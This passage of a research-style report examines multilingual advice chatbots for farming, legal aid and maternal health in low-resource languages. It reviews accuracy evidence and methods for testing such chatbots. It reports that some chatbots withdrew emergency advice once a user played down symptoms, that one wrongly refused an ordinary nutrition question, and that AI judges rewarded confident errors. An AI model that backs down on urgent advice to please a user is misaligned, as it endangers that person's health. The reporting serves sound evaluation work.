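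The Indian government's voice chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, answers questions in several languages about payments to farmers. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that the chatbot has "resolved" over 8.2 million queries but gives no accuracy figure. That total might include queries from farmers who gave up after a wrong answer.

In Pakistan, *Kissan-Dost* gave correct answers to more than 90% of 99 test questions, according to four language models that judged them. The developers generated the questions with a language model, and no agronomist graded the answers. They also published automatic translation scores for each language, from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.83 in Urdu, 0.77 in Sindhi and 0.75 in Punjabi. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.81 in Urdu but zero in Punjabi, so testing it only in Urdu would not have revealed its complete failure in Punjabi.

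Farmers' alternatives to a chatbot are often poor too. Only about 13% of Malawian farmers regularly get advice from trained extension officers, according to the magazine D+C. India has had telephone call centers for farmers since 2004, where human experts give advice in 22 languages. Vijayvargia and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which only 57% of farmers said the advice had solved their problem. The share of calls answered effectively ranged from 46% in Gujarat to 94% in Punjab, possibly because some states had too few experts who spoke the local language. A chatbot that makes some errors could still be better than these services, but a fair comparison would need experts to grade both on the same questions.

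### What is missing on accuracy by language

| Service | Languages | Published evidence on the accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| FarmerChat | 15 | Tests of trained models on English questions |
| AIEP services | Mainly English, Swahili and Hindi | Experts' ratings of models on 114 English questions |
| *Ulangizi* | Chichewa and English | Users' opinions |
| Farm Vaidya | Telugu, with trials in Tamil | No figure |
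| *Krishi Sathi* | Hindi and English | One figure for both languages together |
| Kisan e-Mitra | Several Indian languages | No figure |
| *Kissan-Dost* | Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi and others | Model judges' scores, not split by language |

FarmerChat has the largest gap between what it offers and what its developers have publicly tested. It supported 15 languages by February 2026 (Sharma, 2026, *FarmerChat App By Digital Green India*). Digital Green has published speech recognition results for Hindi, Telugu and Odia, as described earlier, but accurate transcription doesn't guarantee correct advice.

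A list of supported languages can also be misleading. In *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI*, Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2025) say that dynAg, one of the AIEP services, gives advice in Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili as well as Hindi. But in their 2026 technical paper, they say that considerable obstacles remain in Bhojpuri.

One reason for the gap is a lack of test questions. The developers of *KrishokBondhu* (2025), a Bengali phone service, had to design their own evaluation because they found no standard set of farm questions in Bengali, which has far more speakers than most languages discussed here. By April 2025, Digital Green had 5,000 checked questions and answers for Bihar in English and Hindi and was working on sets for other regions. *Beyond the model* (Kpodo, 2026) describes existing tests as fragmented and hard to compare because each project uses its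 own data and criteria.

CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centers, is trying to fill some of these gaps. *Generative AI for Agriculture (GAIA)*, from the network's food policy institute, IFPRI, describes plans for common tests of accuracy, timeliness and how well advice fits different users. In June, IFPRI began working with farm advice organizations in Kenya, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to test AI tools (IFPRI, 2026). An earlier CGIAR working paper, *Understanding Farmer Information Ecosystems in Kenya* (Ng’ang’a, Grossi and colleagues, 2025), found that AI-written advice did not fully meet farmers' needs in four counties, particularly in how well it suited women and local culture.

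### Do farmers harvest more?

The best evidence on harvests comes from a trial of Ama Krushi, a free voice service that advises farmers by phone in the Indian state of Odisha. The trial did not test a chatbot built on a language model. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, randomized when 13,675 rice farmers got access. Farmers with access knew more, used more of the recommended practices, harvested slightly more rice on average and were much less likely to lose a crop.

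The benefits were concentrated in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, where harvests rose by up to 9% and severe crop losses fell by up to 21%. Satellite measurements of plant growth supported the main survey results. Two of the four researchers work for Precision Development, a nonprofit involved in the service, and a third is on its board. The trial shows that good advice by phone can protect a harvest. However, a chatbot that writes a new answer each time can make errors that a service with prepared messages would avoid.

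Users of Virtual Agronomist, a WhatsApp service in several African countries, reported yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of farmers who did not use it, according to Collis and colleagues. This is weak evidence that the service raises yields, because farmers who choose to use it may already have better land, more money or more skill. A gain of 40% to 90% would also be far larger than anything the Odisha trial found.

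Randomized trials of AI chatbots are under way. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a trial of FarmerChat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. Farmers in half the villages get help installing the app, and researchers will compare farming practices, yields and income over two seasons. The trial ends in March 2027.

A second FarmerChat trial covers 317 villages in Ethiopia's Oromia region and runs until December 2027, according to its registration, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*. A third, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, measures fertilizer spending, yields and profits in 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria. Every farmer in the Nigerian trial can use the chatbot in the local language, so the trial can compare ways of presenting advice but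 probably can't show whether farmers do better with the chatbot than without it.

Average yields, like the average ratings in Rwanda, could hide the damage from confident errors. If 95 farmers in 100 harvested 5% more and the other 5 lost half their crop to a wrong dose, the average would still rise by about 2%. The trials would measure safety better if they also counted severe losses, as the Odisha trial did, and checked what the chatbot had told the farmers who suffered them.

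## What is known about legal aid chatbots?

Legal chatbots have even less evidence behind them than farm chatbots. None of the public services described here seems to have published how often its answers are right in any language. Researchers have tested models on Indian and Bangladeshi law, mostly with exam questions, but no comparable test in an African language seems to exist.

### How legal errors differ

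Laws can differ across a border and can change overnight, while malaria responds to much the same drugs on both sides. A legal answer can therefore be correct for another place or an earlier date but wrong for the person who asked.

| Error | Example | Why the user may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Law of the wrong country or state | Someone in Dhaka gets an answer in Bengali based on Indian law | The language and topic are right |
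| Repealed law | Someone in India gets a penalty from the old penal code | The section was in force for more than 160 years |
| Missing deadline | A dismissed worker in South Africa learns that the dismissal was probably unfair, but not that there are 30 days to refer the dispute | Everything in the answer is true |
| Outdated procedure | Someone in Bangladesh hears that they can go straight to court | This was correct until recently |
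| Invented right or court case | The answer cites a judgment that does not exist | A real citation looks the same |

The Bangladeshi example comes from a 2025 change to the country's Legal Aid Act that made mediation mandatory before a case, according to UNDP's *Bangladesh Launches Digital Legal Aid Project to Expand Access to Justice*.

The user's language is a poor guide to which law applies. Bengali speakers live in both India and Bangladesh, and Hindi speakers live in several Indian states with different tenancy laws. Without a tenant's location, a chatbot can't reliably determine whether the landlord may evict them.

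### India's new penal code

On July 1, 2024, India replaced its 1860 penal code with the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS). Suppose the police accuse a man of stealing a phone worth 4,000 rupees in 2026. He has no previous convictions, and he asks a chatbot what punishment he faces. It replies that section 379 of the Indian Penal Code allows up to three years in prison.

The law, section and penalty in the answer are real, but the law no longer applies to new offences. Under section 303 of the BNS, a first offender convicted of stealing goods worth less than 5,000 rupees gets community service if he returns them or their value. A man who expects prison might pay a middleman to get the case dropped.

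Software could catch this error, because the BNS has only 358 sections. But other old numbers now refer to a different offence. Section 302 used to cover murder, but in the BNS it covers words meant to wound religious feelings, and murder is section 103.

Replacing every old section number with a new one would cause other errors. The old code generally still governs offences committed before July 2024, even if the trial comes later. If the man took the phone in May 2024, section 379 would normally be the right place to start. It would also be right for a theft in Dhaka today, because Bangladesh still uses the 1860 code. The correct section depends on where and when the offence happened, and the user may not mention either.

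Strong models often apply the wrong law even in a language with plenty of data. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, built a test from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued after China's Civil Code replaced several older laws in 2021. They gave nine models samples of the cases and asked them to list the provisions that applied. The models scored above 70% when the new code governed the case, but below 25% when an older law did. Most of the errors came from applying the new code to old events.

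When asked whether a provision came from the old or the new law, the models answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. A short reminder to consider when the events happened raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 24% to 42%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from about 14% to about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from about 2% to about 11%.

In India, models could instead favour outdated law, because most writing about Indian criminal law predates the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS). *IPBench* (2025), a test of intellectual property law in Chinese and English, reports models relying on obsolete law, which it calls "obsolescence error". A developer in India should test for this mistake and for the opposite one, applying new law where the old law still governs.

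### Services in India

Jugalbandi is a chatbot that OpenNyAI, a group applying AI to legal problems, built with Microsoft and the research center AI4Bharat. It grew out of work on translating court judgments, according to Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access*. Users send a text or voice message on WhatsApp. The software transcribes speech, translates the question into English and searches a set of documents for the answer, according to *Making Government Multilingual*. Because it relies on translation, Jugalbandi can make the translation errors described earlier.

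Most of the published detail is about government benefits, not legal disputes. In 2023, the chatbot Jugalbandi covered 10 of India's 22 official languages and 171 of about 20,000 government programs, according to an OpenNyAI lawyer quoted by Telangana Today. That is less than 1%, so the service needs to detect when a question falls outside its documents.

Other developers can build on Jugalbandi. The ABA Journal reports that it has been used to explain the rights of workers and victims of domestic violence. It also describes a developer who was using Jugalbandi for a Telugu legal chatbot whose source material was in English. None of these accounts gives an accuracy figure or describes lawyers checking the answers.

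On January 1, 2026, India's law ministry announced Nyaya Setu, a WhatsApp chatbot for questions about family, property, criminal and civil law. It can refer users to volunteer lawyers through two existing legal aid programs, according to Kharade (2026), in *'Nyaya Setu' Launched By Indian Govt On WhatsApp*. After the launch, Outlook Money's *Free Legal Aid On WhatsApp* found that the chatbot returned only an error message, and users complained of the same problem.

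In March, officials unveiled a version of Nyaya Setu that answers spoken questions in several Indian languages. Its answers follow the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), according to The Mainstream's *Nyaya Setu launched as AI legal assistant with multilingual support* (2026). That criminal code took effect in July 2024, so this should help with recent offences, but it is unclear how the chatbot handles earlier ones. Its speech and translation software comes from Bhashini, which confused paddy with money when translating for the farm services.

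### Services in Uganda and South Africa

BarefootLaw, a Ugandan nonprofit, gives free legal help by phone, text message and social media. Lawyers have a larger role here than in the Indian services. Paralegals or assistant lawyers draft each reply and a head lawyer approves it, according to DSSG Fellowship's *Reducing response times to citizen legal questions across Africa*.

BarefootLaw launched an AI assistant called Winnie in 2019, before chatbots built on large language models were common. BarefootLaw receives about 100 questions a day, and lawyers took an average of 72 hours to reply. It hoped Winnie would cut this to 24 hours, The Round Table reports. It is unclear whether Winnie met that target, which languages it handles well, or whether a lawyer still approves every reply.

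Rights CoLab reports that over 940,000 people have had access to BarefootLaw's information and that BarefootLaw has helped close to 18,000 of them, about 2%, to resolve their problems conclusively. Many of the others may only have wanted information, so the low percentage doesn't show that they got bad answers. But the number of users is a poor measure of how many people a service has helped.

South Africa's My AI Lawyer is a commercial service on WhatsApp and the web that costs 49 to 99 rand a month. *My AI Lawyer broadens access to legal services* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports more than 30,000 users and 150,000 questions, mainly on labor, civil and family law. The only published measure of the service's quality seems to be a 70% satisfaction rating on a page from Microsoft, whose cloud software it uses. The page lists letters in multiple languages and better accuracy on complex cases as future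 plans.

As with farm advice, a user can be satisfied with an answer and discover only later that it left out something vital, such as the 30-day limit.

### Real questions in Bengali

The test closest to real use comes from Bangladesh. For *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues collected 250 questions from a Facebook group where verified lawyers answer the public. Four models answered in Bengali, in five sentences or fewer. Three Bangladeshi lawyers then helped score the answers to 50 of the harder questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them.

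| Model | Lawyers: factual accuracy | Lawyers: overall | Model judge: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.37 | 4.25 | 3.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.11 | 3.96 | 3.77 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.59 | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.49 | 3.38 | 3.18 |

These are good scores for fairly small or old models. But Aftahee and colleagues found invented court cases, wrong procedures and potentially harmful advice. They don't report how many answers contained such errors, which a service would most need to know. They left out questions with heavy dialect. They also didn't test the same questions in English, so the results don't show how much accuracy the models lost in Bengali.

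### Bar exams in Bangla and English

In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared the two languages by giving six small open-weight models 199 questions from Bangladesh's 2022 and 2023 bar exams, in the original Bangla (Bengali) and in machine-translated English. They asked each question four times, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position. A question counted as correct only if the model answered correctly all four times, so guessing would score about 0.4%. The table shows results for the four strongest models, with and without sections of law found by search software.

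| Model | Bangla, no law | English, no law | Bangla, with search | English, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 8.5% | 21.1% | 37.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 9.5% | 28.1% | 28.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2.5% | 14.6% | 23.1% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 20.1% | 14.1% | 43.7% |

All four models did much worse in Bangla than in English. The strict scoring widens some of the gaps because it also penalizes unstable answers. With the options in one fixed order, Qwen3.5 4B scored 56% in Bangla and 68% in English. Lawyers did not check the English translations, but translation errors would more likely hide part of the gap than create it.

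The exam doesn't show whether the search software found the right section, so Mahadi and colleagues wrote 150 easier questions and gave the models the right section along with four others from the same law. Five of the six models improved by 15 to 19 points, and Qwen3.5 4B reached 94%. The benefit was about as large in Bangla as in English. A small model can evidently use the right law in Bangla, so finding that law may be the harder part.

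*Mina*, a legal assistant for Bangladesh that works in Bengali and English, also depends on search. It first searches 595 acts for relevant laws and then looks for sections within them, because a simpler search mixed provisions from unrelated acts. Wasi, Faisal and Islam (2025) report that this search and other tools raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the 2022 multiple-choice exam from 30% to 77%, above the pass mark of 50%.

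The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Without the search, GPT-4o scored 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some answers may have been marked wrong because of their format. Mahadi and colleagues found that one of their models scored 4% when the software accepted only an exact answer line, but 51% when it read the model's preferred option directly.

*Mina*'s written exam results should also be read with caution. With all its tools, Llama 3.1 70B failed the 2022 multiple-choice exam with 42%, but law teachers gave its written answers 80%. Format problems could explain part of the difference, but the markers may also have given fluent answers too much credit. Wasi and colleagues chose the written questions partly by how confident and consistent the model was on them, which probably raised the scores further.

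*Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026) describes a model that runs on a phone and searches the constitution and national laws. Its legal reasoning was less precise in Bangla, because most of its training data was in English. It has no court judgments to search, so it can't reliably answer a question that depends on how judges have interpreted a law.

### What can other legal tests show?

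The largest test for Hindi is *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025), which has 74,166 questions from Indian exams in law, farming, finance and traditional medicine. GPT-4o answered 76% of the law questions correctly, and models generally did better in English than in Hindi in all four subjects. The questions come from past exams, so some of the answers marked correct may be based on the old penal code. If so, a model that knew only the current law would lose marks.

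Exams also leave out much of what a client needs. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models consistently passed India's multiple-choice law exams, but none beat the best human candidate on long answers. The lawyers who graded the long answers criticized how the models handled procedure and citations, and someone without a lawyer would struggle to correct mistakes in either.

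Developers of African services have to rely on tests from elsewhere, most of them in English. These tests can reveal general weaknesses, such as the fact that adding a legal database does not guarantee accuracy. Aftahee and colleagues cite a study in which commercial research tools for lawyers gave false information in 17% to 33% of answers. But a model that scores well on American law may not know Ugandan land law or be able to explain it in Luganda. Testing the model on Ugandan law in English would show whether it knows the law, and it would usually do no better in Luganda.

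### Should a chatbot give legal advice?

Legal information is a general statement of the law, such as "you have 30 days to refer a dismissal." Legal advice applies the law to one person's situation, such as "your dismissal was unfair, so reject the settlement." Many countries restrict who may give legal advice, so whether a service is lawful can depend on which of the two it provides.

One reason to let chatbots do more than make referrals is that many people have no lawyer to turn to. Uganda has about 4,900 advocates for more than 40 million people, or one for every 8,000, according to the Civic Tech Innovation Network. Bangladesh has about one lawyer for every 4,000 people, and Aftahee and colleagues note that even basic advice can cost several thousand taka. Wasi and colleagues estimate that an answer from *Mina* costs less than 1% of a typical consultation. A chatbot also lets people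 ask about divorce or domestic violence without telling anyone they know.

The argument for limiting a service to navigation and referral is that legal mistakes can be hard to reverse, and the right advice often depends on facts the user hasn't mentioned. A person may lose a claim, sign away land or confess to an offence before anyone notices the error. Mahadi and colleagues warn that passing a bar exam is no evidence that a model is competent to give legal advice.

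Referring users to legal help works only if someone is available to provide it. Bangladesh is building a digital system that connects people in eight districts to government legal aid, according to UNDP's *Digital Legal Aid Services to Improve Access to Justice* (2026). Even a chatbot that directs people to services without giving legal advice must get the law right. For example, it would make a legal error if it sent someone in Bangladesh to court when they first needed mediation.

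The evidence best supports a service that gives general information from current, local law and leaves a lawyer to apply it wherever the user can reach one in time. Models do better when they are given the right section of the law, but nobody has shown that they can safely judge an individual case in a low-resource language. Such a service would still be useful. For example, the dismissed worker in South Africa can act on the 30-day deadline without a chatbot's opinion on whether the dismissal was fair.

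## How should a service be tested before launch?

A developer should test each language and each kind of question separately, because a good score on routine questions in English is weak evidence of how a chatbot will handle an emergency described in Assamese. The steps below start with cheap tests that a developer can repeat often and end with a pilot.

| Step | What the developer does | What it can reveal |
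|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect questions | Gathers messages that users have already sent to a hotline or messaging service | Topics and wording that exam questions leave out |
| 2. Write and grade | Has native speakers fill the gaps, and local doctors, agronomists or lawyers grade the answers | Wrong advice in fluent language |
| 3. Test each part | Checks speech recognition, translation, triage (sorting messages by urgency) and retrieval one at a time | Which part causes the errors |
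| 4. Test the whole service by voice | Has native speakers call from ordinary phones and hold full conversations | Errors that appear only when the parts work together |
| 5. Run a supervised pilot | Opens the service to a limited group while experts check the answers | Questions that nobody predicted |

None of the four projects described below tested its chatbot by voice, but together they cover most of the other steps.

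### An Indian maternal health chatbot

The most complete example is *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked with a health technology company, a public health nonprofit and a hospital in India. The company already sent scripted weekly messages about pregnancy over WhatsApp in English, Hindi and Assamese, and it invited users to type in questions, although the service could not yet answer them. This gave the team 781 real questions before the chatbot existed. Many were short, vague or in a mixture of languages.

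The chatbot first determines whether a message is about pregnancy, the weeks after birth or a newborn, because the urgency of a symptom can depend on the stage. Under the team's rules, a severe headache with changes in vision is an emergency during pregnancy but needs same-day care after birth. The chatbot then sorts the message by urgency. Urgent messages get a fixed reply written by experts. For other messages, it retrieves passages from maternal health guidelines, and GPT-4-Turbo uses them to write an answer. GPT-4-Turbo can also mark a message as urgent at this point.

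To test the triage, the partners wrote 150 patient profiles and decided how urgent each one was. The team turned the profiles into messages like the ones users send.

| What the patient needed | Cases | Cases the chatbot treated as urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care now | 45 | 43 (95.6%) |
| Care the same day | 45 | 35 (77.8%) |
| An ordinary answer | 60 | 9 (15.0%) |

The chatbot caught 78 of the 90 urgent cases, a recall of 86.7%. This figure slightly overstates its performance, because an emergency counted as caught even if the reply recommended only same-day care.

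Recall was 87% to 88% in each of the three languages, but there were too few cases to show that the chatbot was equally safe in all of them. If each language had 30 urgent cases and the chatbot caught 26, its true recall could be from about 70% to 95%. The accuracy figures are also inconsistent, because overall accuracy (86.0%) was lower than the accuracy given for any single language (86.2% to 90.7%).

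The retrieval test used 100 questions that a language model wrote from the guidelines. Each needed evidence from several passages, 6.5 on average. The best search method put at least one needed passage in its first five results for 83% of the questions, but those results included only 34% of the needed passages. A chatbot working from those results might list the symptoms of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, but leave out the blood pressure at which to seek care.

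The team chose a different search method that did slightly worse on this test (74% and 29%) but more often found passages about danger signs and led to better answers to the real questions. If the team had tested only retrieval, it would probably have chosen the method that scored higher.

The AI model Gemini Pro then scored answers to all 781 real questions on 14 criteria, from 1 (best) to 3. The version with both triage and retrieval scored best on correctness, at 1.39, compared with 1.46 to 1.57 for versions that lacked one or both. Its answers were slightly less complete than the plain model's.

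This test also exposed a fault the triage test had missed. The fixed replies existed only in English, so someone who reported heavy bleeding in Assamese would have received emergency instructions they might not be able to read. The triage test would have counted that message as handled correctly. Jha and colleagues concluded that each language needed its own fixed replies.

Three medical professionals rated 59 of the ordinary answers and found serious errors in two. One answer treated slow growth of the fetus as possibly normal without stressing that a clinician should check it. The other reassured a user by assuming a stage of pregnancy that the user had not mentioned. The experts found no serious safety problems in the 59 answers, including these two, but the true rate could still be as high as 6.1%. Sixteen of the answers had only one reviewer, and some came from a version without retrieval.

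### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital could catch every emergency, but it would also frighten people, cost them money and fill clinics with patients who don't need care. In the Indian chatbot, this balance depends partly on two similarity thresholds. When a message contains no explicit warning phrase, the software compares it with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. It recommends same-day care if the similarity reaches 0.30 and emergency care if it reaches 0.50. Lowering these thresholds would catch more emergencies but cause more needless referrals.

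The partners settled difficult cases by discussion and preferred too many referrals to too few. A developer making the same choice needs to know how many real messages will be urgent. In the triage test, 60% were. If only 20 of every 1,000 real messages were urgent and the chatbot performed as it did in the test, it would catch about 17 of the 20 and miss 3. It would also refer 147 of the 980 users whose messages were not urgent, so about nine in ten referrals would be unnecessary.

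False alarms appear to be much rarer among the real questions. Only 17 of the 781 triggered a fixed reply, and only 4 of those replies told the user to seek urgent care. The nonurgent cases in the triage test were probably closer to emergencies than most real questions are. A developer therefore needs a set of difficult cases to measure missed emergencies and a separate set of ordinary messages to measure needless referrals.

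Experts agreed with all four urgent referrals. In the other 13 fixed replies, the chatbot refused questions as outside its scope, and two of these refusals were wrong. One was a response to an ordinary question about nutrition, and the other to a vague description of pain that might have been a crisis. The experts checked only messages that had triggered a fixed reply, so this part of the study can't show how many emergencies the chatbot missed.

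### Questions from the community

A new service may have no messages to collect. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a method for writing realistic ones. The researchers interviewed five Indian civil society groups about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. They then paid 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write health questions from their own lives. The project ran from June to August 2025 and produced 810 questions, 270 in each language.

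Many of these questions are unlikely to appear in a medical exam. One person with dengue asked whether eating papaya leaves would help. Someone else asked what to do when older relatives say to breastfeed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. The writers received 10 rupees per question, so the questions cost 8,100 rupees (less than $100), excluding training and coordination.

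The questions were mostly about less urgent matters, so they can't replace a set of emergencies written by clinicians. The examples given to the writers also influenced them, and several wrote about rat bites after seeing an example about snakebite. Hamna and colleagues had 260 questions from a real chatbot's records translated into each language, but left them out of the evaluation because many made little sense without the rest of the conversation. A developer who collects old messages should therefore keep the earlier messages from each conversation too.

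Native speakers who rated answers from three models were confident about clarity and relevance but found it hard to judge accuracy. Grading needs both native speakers, who can judge whether a user would understand the answer, and a doctor, agronomist or lawyer, who can judge whether it is right. If no expert speaks the language, a bilingual person can translate the answers, but should keep any mistakes in them.

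The same approach should work for farming and law, with questions that vary the facts the answer depends on. An agronomist could ask about the same pest on two crops, and a lawyer could ask about the same theft before and after a change in the law. A chatbot that gives the same answer to both versions has probably ignored the difference.

### How reliable are model judges?

Language models that grade a chatbot's answers are useful for comparing versions of it, but in low-resource languages they are too unreliable to decide whether it is safe. In the Samiksha project, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, gave nearly every answer close to full marks. Their scores had a correlation of 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's scores. A developer who relied on GPT-4o would have chosen Sarvam-M, while people preferred the answers from Qwen3. However, the human raters were not medical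 experts, so the low correlation doesn't show that the models were wrong about accuracy.

In the maternal health study, an early version of the judge agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked down answers that admitted uncertainty and gave high scores to fluent but unsupported claims, so it would have favored confident errors. It also treated correct Indian guidelines as mistakes. The team then gave the judge the retrieved passages and instructed it to check whether they supported each claim. After this change, its correctness scores were within half a point of the experts' average for 81% of answers, about as close as the experts were to one another. On a stricter measure, where 1 is full agreement, the judge's agreement with the experts was still lower than the experts' agreement with one another (0.31 against 0.45).

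A judge that relies on the retrieved passages can't notice when a passage is wrong, as some of the Rajasthan chatbot's were.

Researchers often use AI models to judge answers without checking those judges in the languages being tested. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers. Eight reported no check of the judge, and some others checked it only in English. The review cites a study of 25 languages in which judges' verdicts were inconsistent (an average agreement of about 0.3), especially in low-resource languages. Larger judges were not reliably better. In another study, GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

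*M-GATE* (2026) found much better agreement. On 100 items in low-resource languages, the average score of three AI judges correlated at 0.80 with the average score of three people, and the judges were neither harsher nor more lenient overall. But these scores were for the quality of the language, and a model that can recognize good Swahili may still fail to detect a wrong dose.

A judge's scores can also be too high or too low. As earlier sections described, a judge overestimated the benefit of the Kenyan clinic tool but gave Bengali legal answers lower marks than lawyers did.

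Before using an AI judge, a developer should have experts grade about 100 answers in each language and compare their grades with the judge's. The sample should include planted errors, such as a dose with an extra zero or a missing "not". If the judge misses 10 of 50 planted errors, it will probably miss many real ones too. Even a judge that passes is best used to compare versions of the service and to find suspicious answers for experts to read. People should count the dangerous errors.

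### When a consistent chatbot is consistently wrong

Developers often test whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. *HerHealthEval* (Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues, 2026) shows how this test can mislead. The study presented 90 women's health cases in six wordings each, including clinical, everyday and worried ones, in English, French and Arabic. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to rate how urgent each case was. The correct label was "see a doctor" for 174 of the 540 messages in each language.

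The team then fine-tuned the model on examples in all three languages. The table shows the results before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after the team corrected a fault in the training data.

| Result | Before | After fine-tuning | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See a doctor" cases labeled routine, English | 71.8% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| "See a doctor" cases labeled routine, French | 63.2% | 99.4% | 57.2% |
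| "See a doctor" cases labeled routine, Arabic | 63.8% | 99.4% | 55.8% |
| Overall accuracy on urgency, French | 68.5% | 64.6% | 67.7% |
| Cases with the same urgency label for all six wordings, French | 54.4% | 97.8% | 46.7% |

After fine-tuning, the model labeled nearly every French and Arabic case as routine. This made its labels very consistent, and because most of the cases were routine, its overall accuracy fell by only about 4 points in French and 3 in Arabic. A developer who checked only consistency and overall accuracy might have launched it. The English results would not have revealed the problem either.

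The cause was a rule that labeled training examples by searching for English words that suggest a visit to a doctor. The team had applied it to French and Arabic translations, which lacked those words, so it marked far too many cases as routine. When the team took each label from the English original instead, the model did better than before fine-tuning, but it still labeled more than half of the "see a doctor" cases routine.

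Fine-tuning also stopped the model from detecting when a message left out important details. It detected 81% to 89% of such messages before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards, and the correction did not restore this ability. The civil society groups in the Samiksha project wanted chatbots to begin by asking for missing details, and one of the two serious errors in the maternal health study came from assuming a detail that the user had not given. Tests should therefore include incomplete questions to check whether the chatbot asks for the missing details.

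French and Arabic are not low-resource languages, and the exact rates are uncertain because a keyword rule also supplied the "correct" labels in the test. But the same fault could occur in any language if a developer translates English training data and labels the translations with English rules.

### Simulated patients

Testers need conversations of several turns to see what happens when a user argues with the advice. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested this on three WhatsApp health chatbots. One gives diabetes and lifestyle coaching to women in Kenya, one answers questions about children's hearing in South Africa, and one checks whether people in India can safely join a breathing exercise program. A language model played the users, writing in languages such as Swahili, isiZulu and Hindi mixed with English. Local staff based these simulated users on real conversations.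 Each chatbot ran on two models, and the tests covered more than 5,000 turns of conversation.

The chatbots often recognized an emergency and then withdrew the advice when the user played it down. In one test, a user who was 32 weeks pregnant reported that the baby was moving less, which needs urgent care. The user then said that babies sleep a lot, and the chatbot agreed that a few small movements could be normal. The user had given no medical reason to change the advice. Real users might also play down symptoms because they are frightened, can't afford care or don't want to lose a day's work.

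At first, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its emergency advice in only 2 of 9 such scenarios. After the team changed its instructions and software, it did so in all 9. The Indian chatbot initially accepted 4 of 18 people who should have been excluded or referred, and the revised version accepted none of 14. These results are encouraging, but finding no errors in 14 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to 19%. The team also used failures in these tests to decide what to change, so new scenarios would test the changes more fairly.

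Some failures came from the software around the model. One conversation closed when the user replied with a polite "thanks" or "sawa" (Swahili for "okay"), although the chatbot had just raised a concern about dangerously high blood pressure. In another, the chatbot asked for a clinician's review and returned the user to the main menu. The user's next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to the menu instead of the chatbot or a person. A test of the model alone would not have found these faults, and rewriting its instructions could not fix them.

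Satisfaction ratings would probably not have revealed the withdrawn advice either, because people who want reassurance tend to be pleased when they get it.

Each round of simulations took a few hours, compared with an estimated several weeks for a comparable manual test. Simulated users vary less than real ones and cannot replace them. The same model played the users and judged the conversations, and a single clinician decided the correct level of urgency in Kenya and in South Africa. UserTrace, the company that developed the method, led the study and so has an interest in the result.

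### Testing by voice

If users will phone the service, the developer should test it by phone. Native speakers of different ages and dialects can call from the places where users will call and read the test questions aloud or, better, retell them in their own words. The team compares the spoken and typed results for the same questions. If the spoken results are worse, the cause is speech recognition or the way people talk, because the model and the documents are the same.

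Speech recognition errors can greatly reduce the share of emergencies a chatbot catches. The maternal health chatbot caught 95.6% of the most urgent cases when it received clean text. If speech recognition lost the main point of 10% of messages, as it did in the noisiest Hindi farm recordings, and the chatbot missed every emergency in those messages, it would catch about 86% of the most urgent cases (0.90 × 95.6%).

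The team should also test the spoken reply. A listener who hasn't seen the text can write down each dose, date and phone number they hear, and the team can count how many match the text.

### How many answers are enough?

Finding no dangerous errors in a test doesn't mean that there are none. The reasoning is the same as for abstention thresholds, but with 95% confidence instead of 90%. If none of n answers is dangerous, the true rate p could still be as high as:

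p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Answers tested, none dangerous | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a test of 300 answers finds no dangerous errors, as many as one answer in 100 could still be dangerous. At that rate, a service that answers 10,000 questions a month would give 100 dangerous answers each month. If the graders miss one dangerous error in five, the upper limit on the dangerous-error rate rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%.

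These figures apply to one language at a time. Suppose a developer spreads the 300 answers over five languages, 60 in each, and the service makes dangerous errors in 3% of its answers in one language. The chance of finding no dangerous errors in that language's 60 answers is 0.97⁶⁰, or 16%, so a language that should fail would pass about one time in six.

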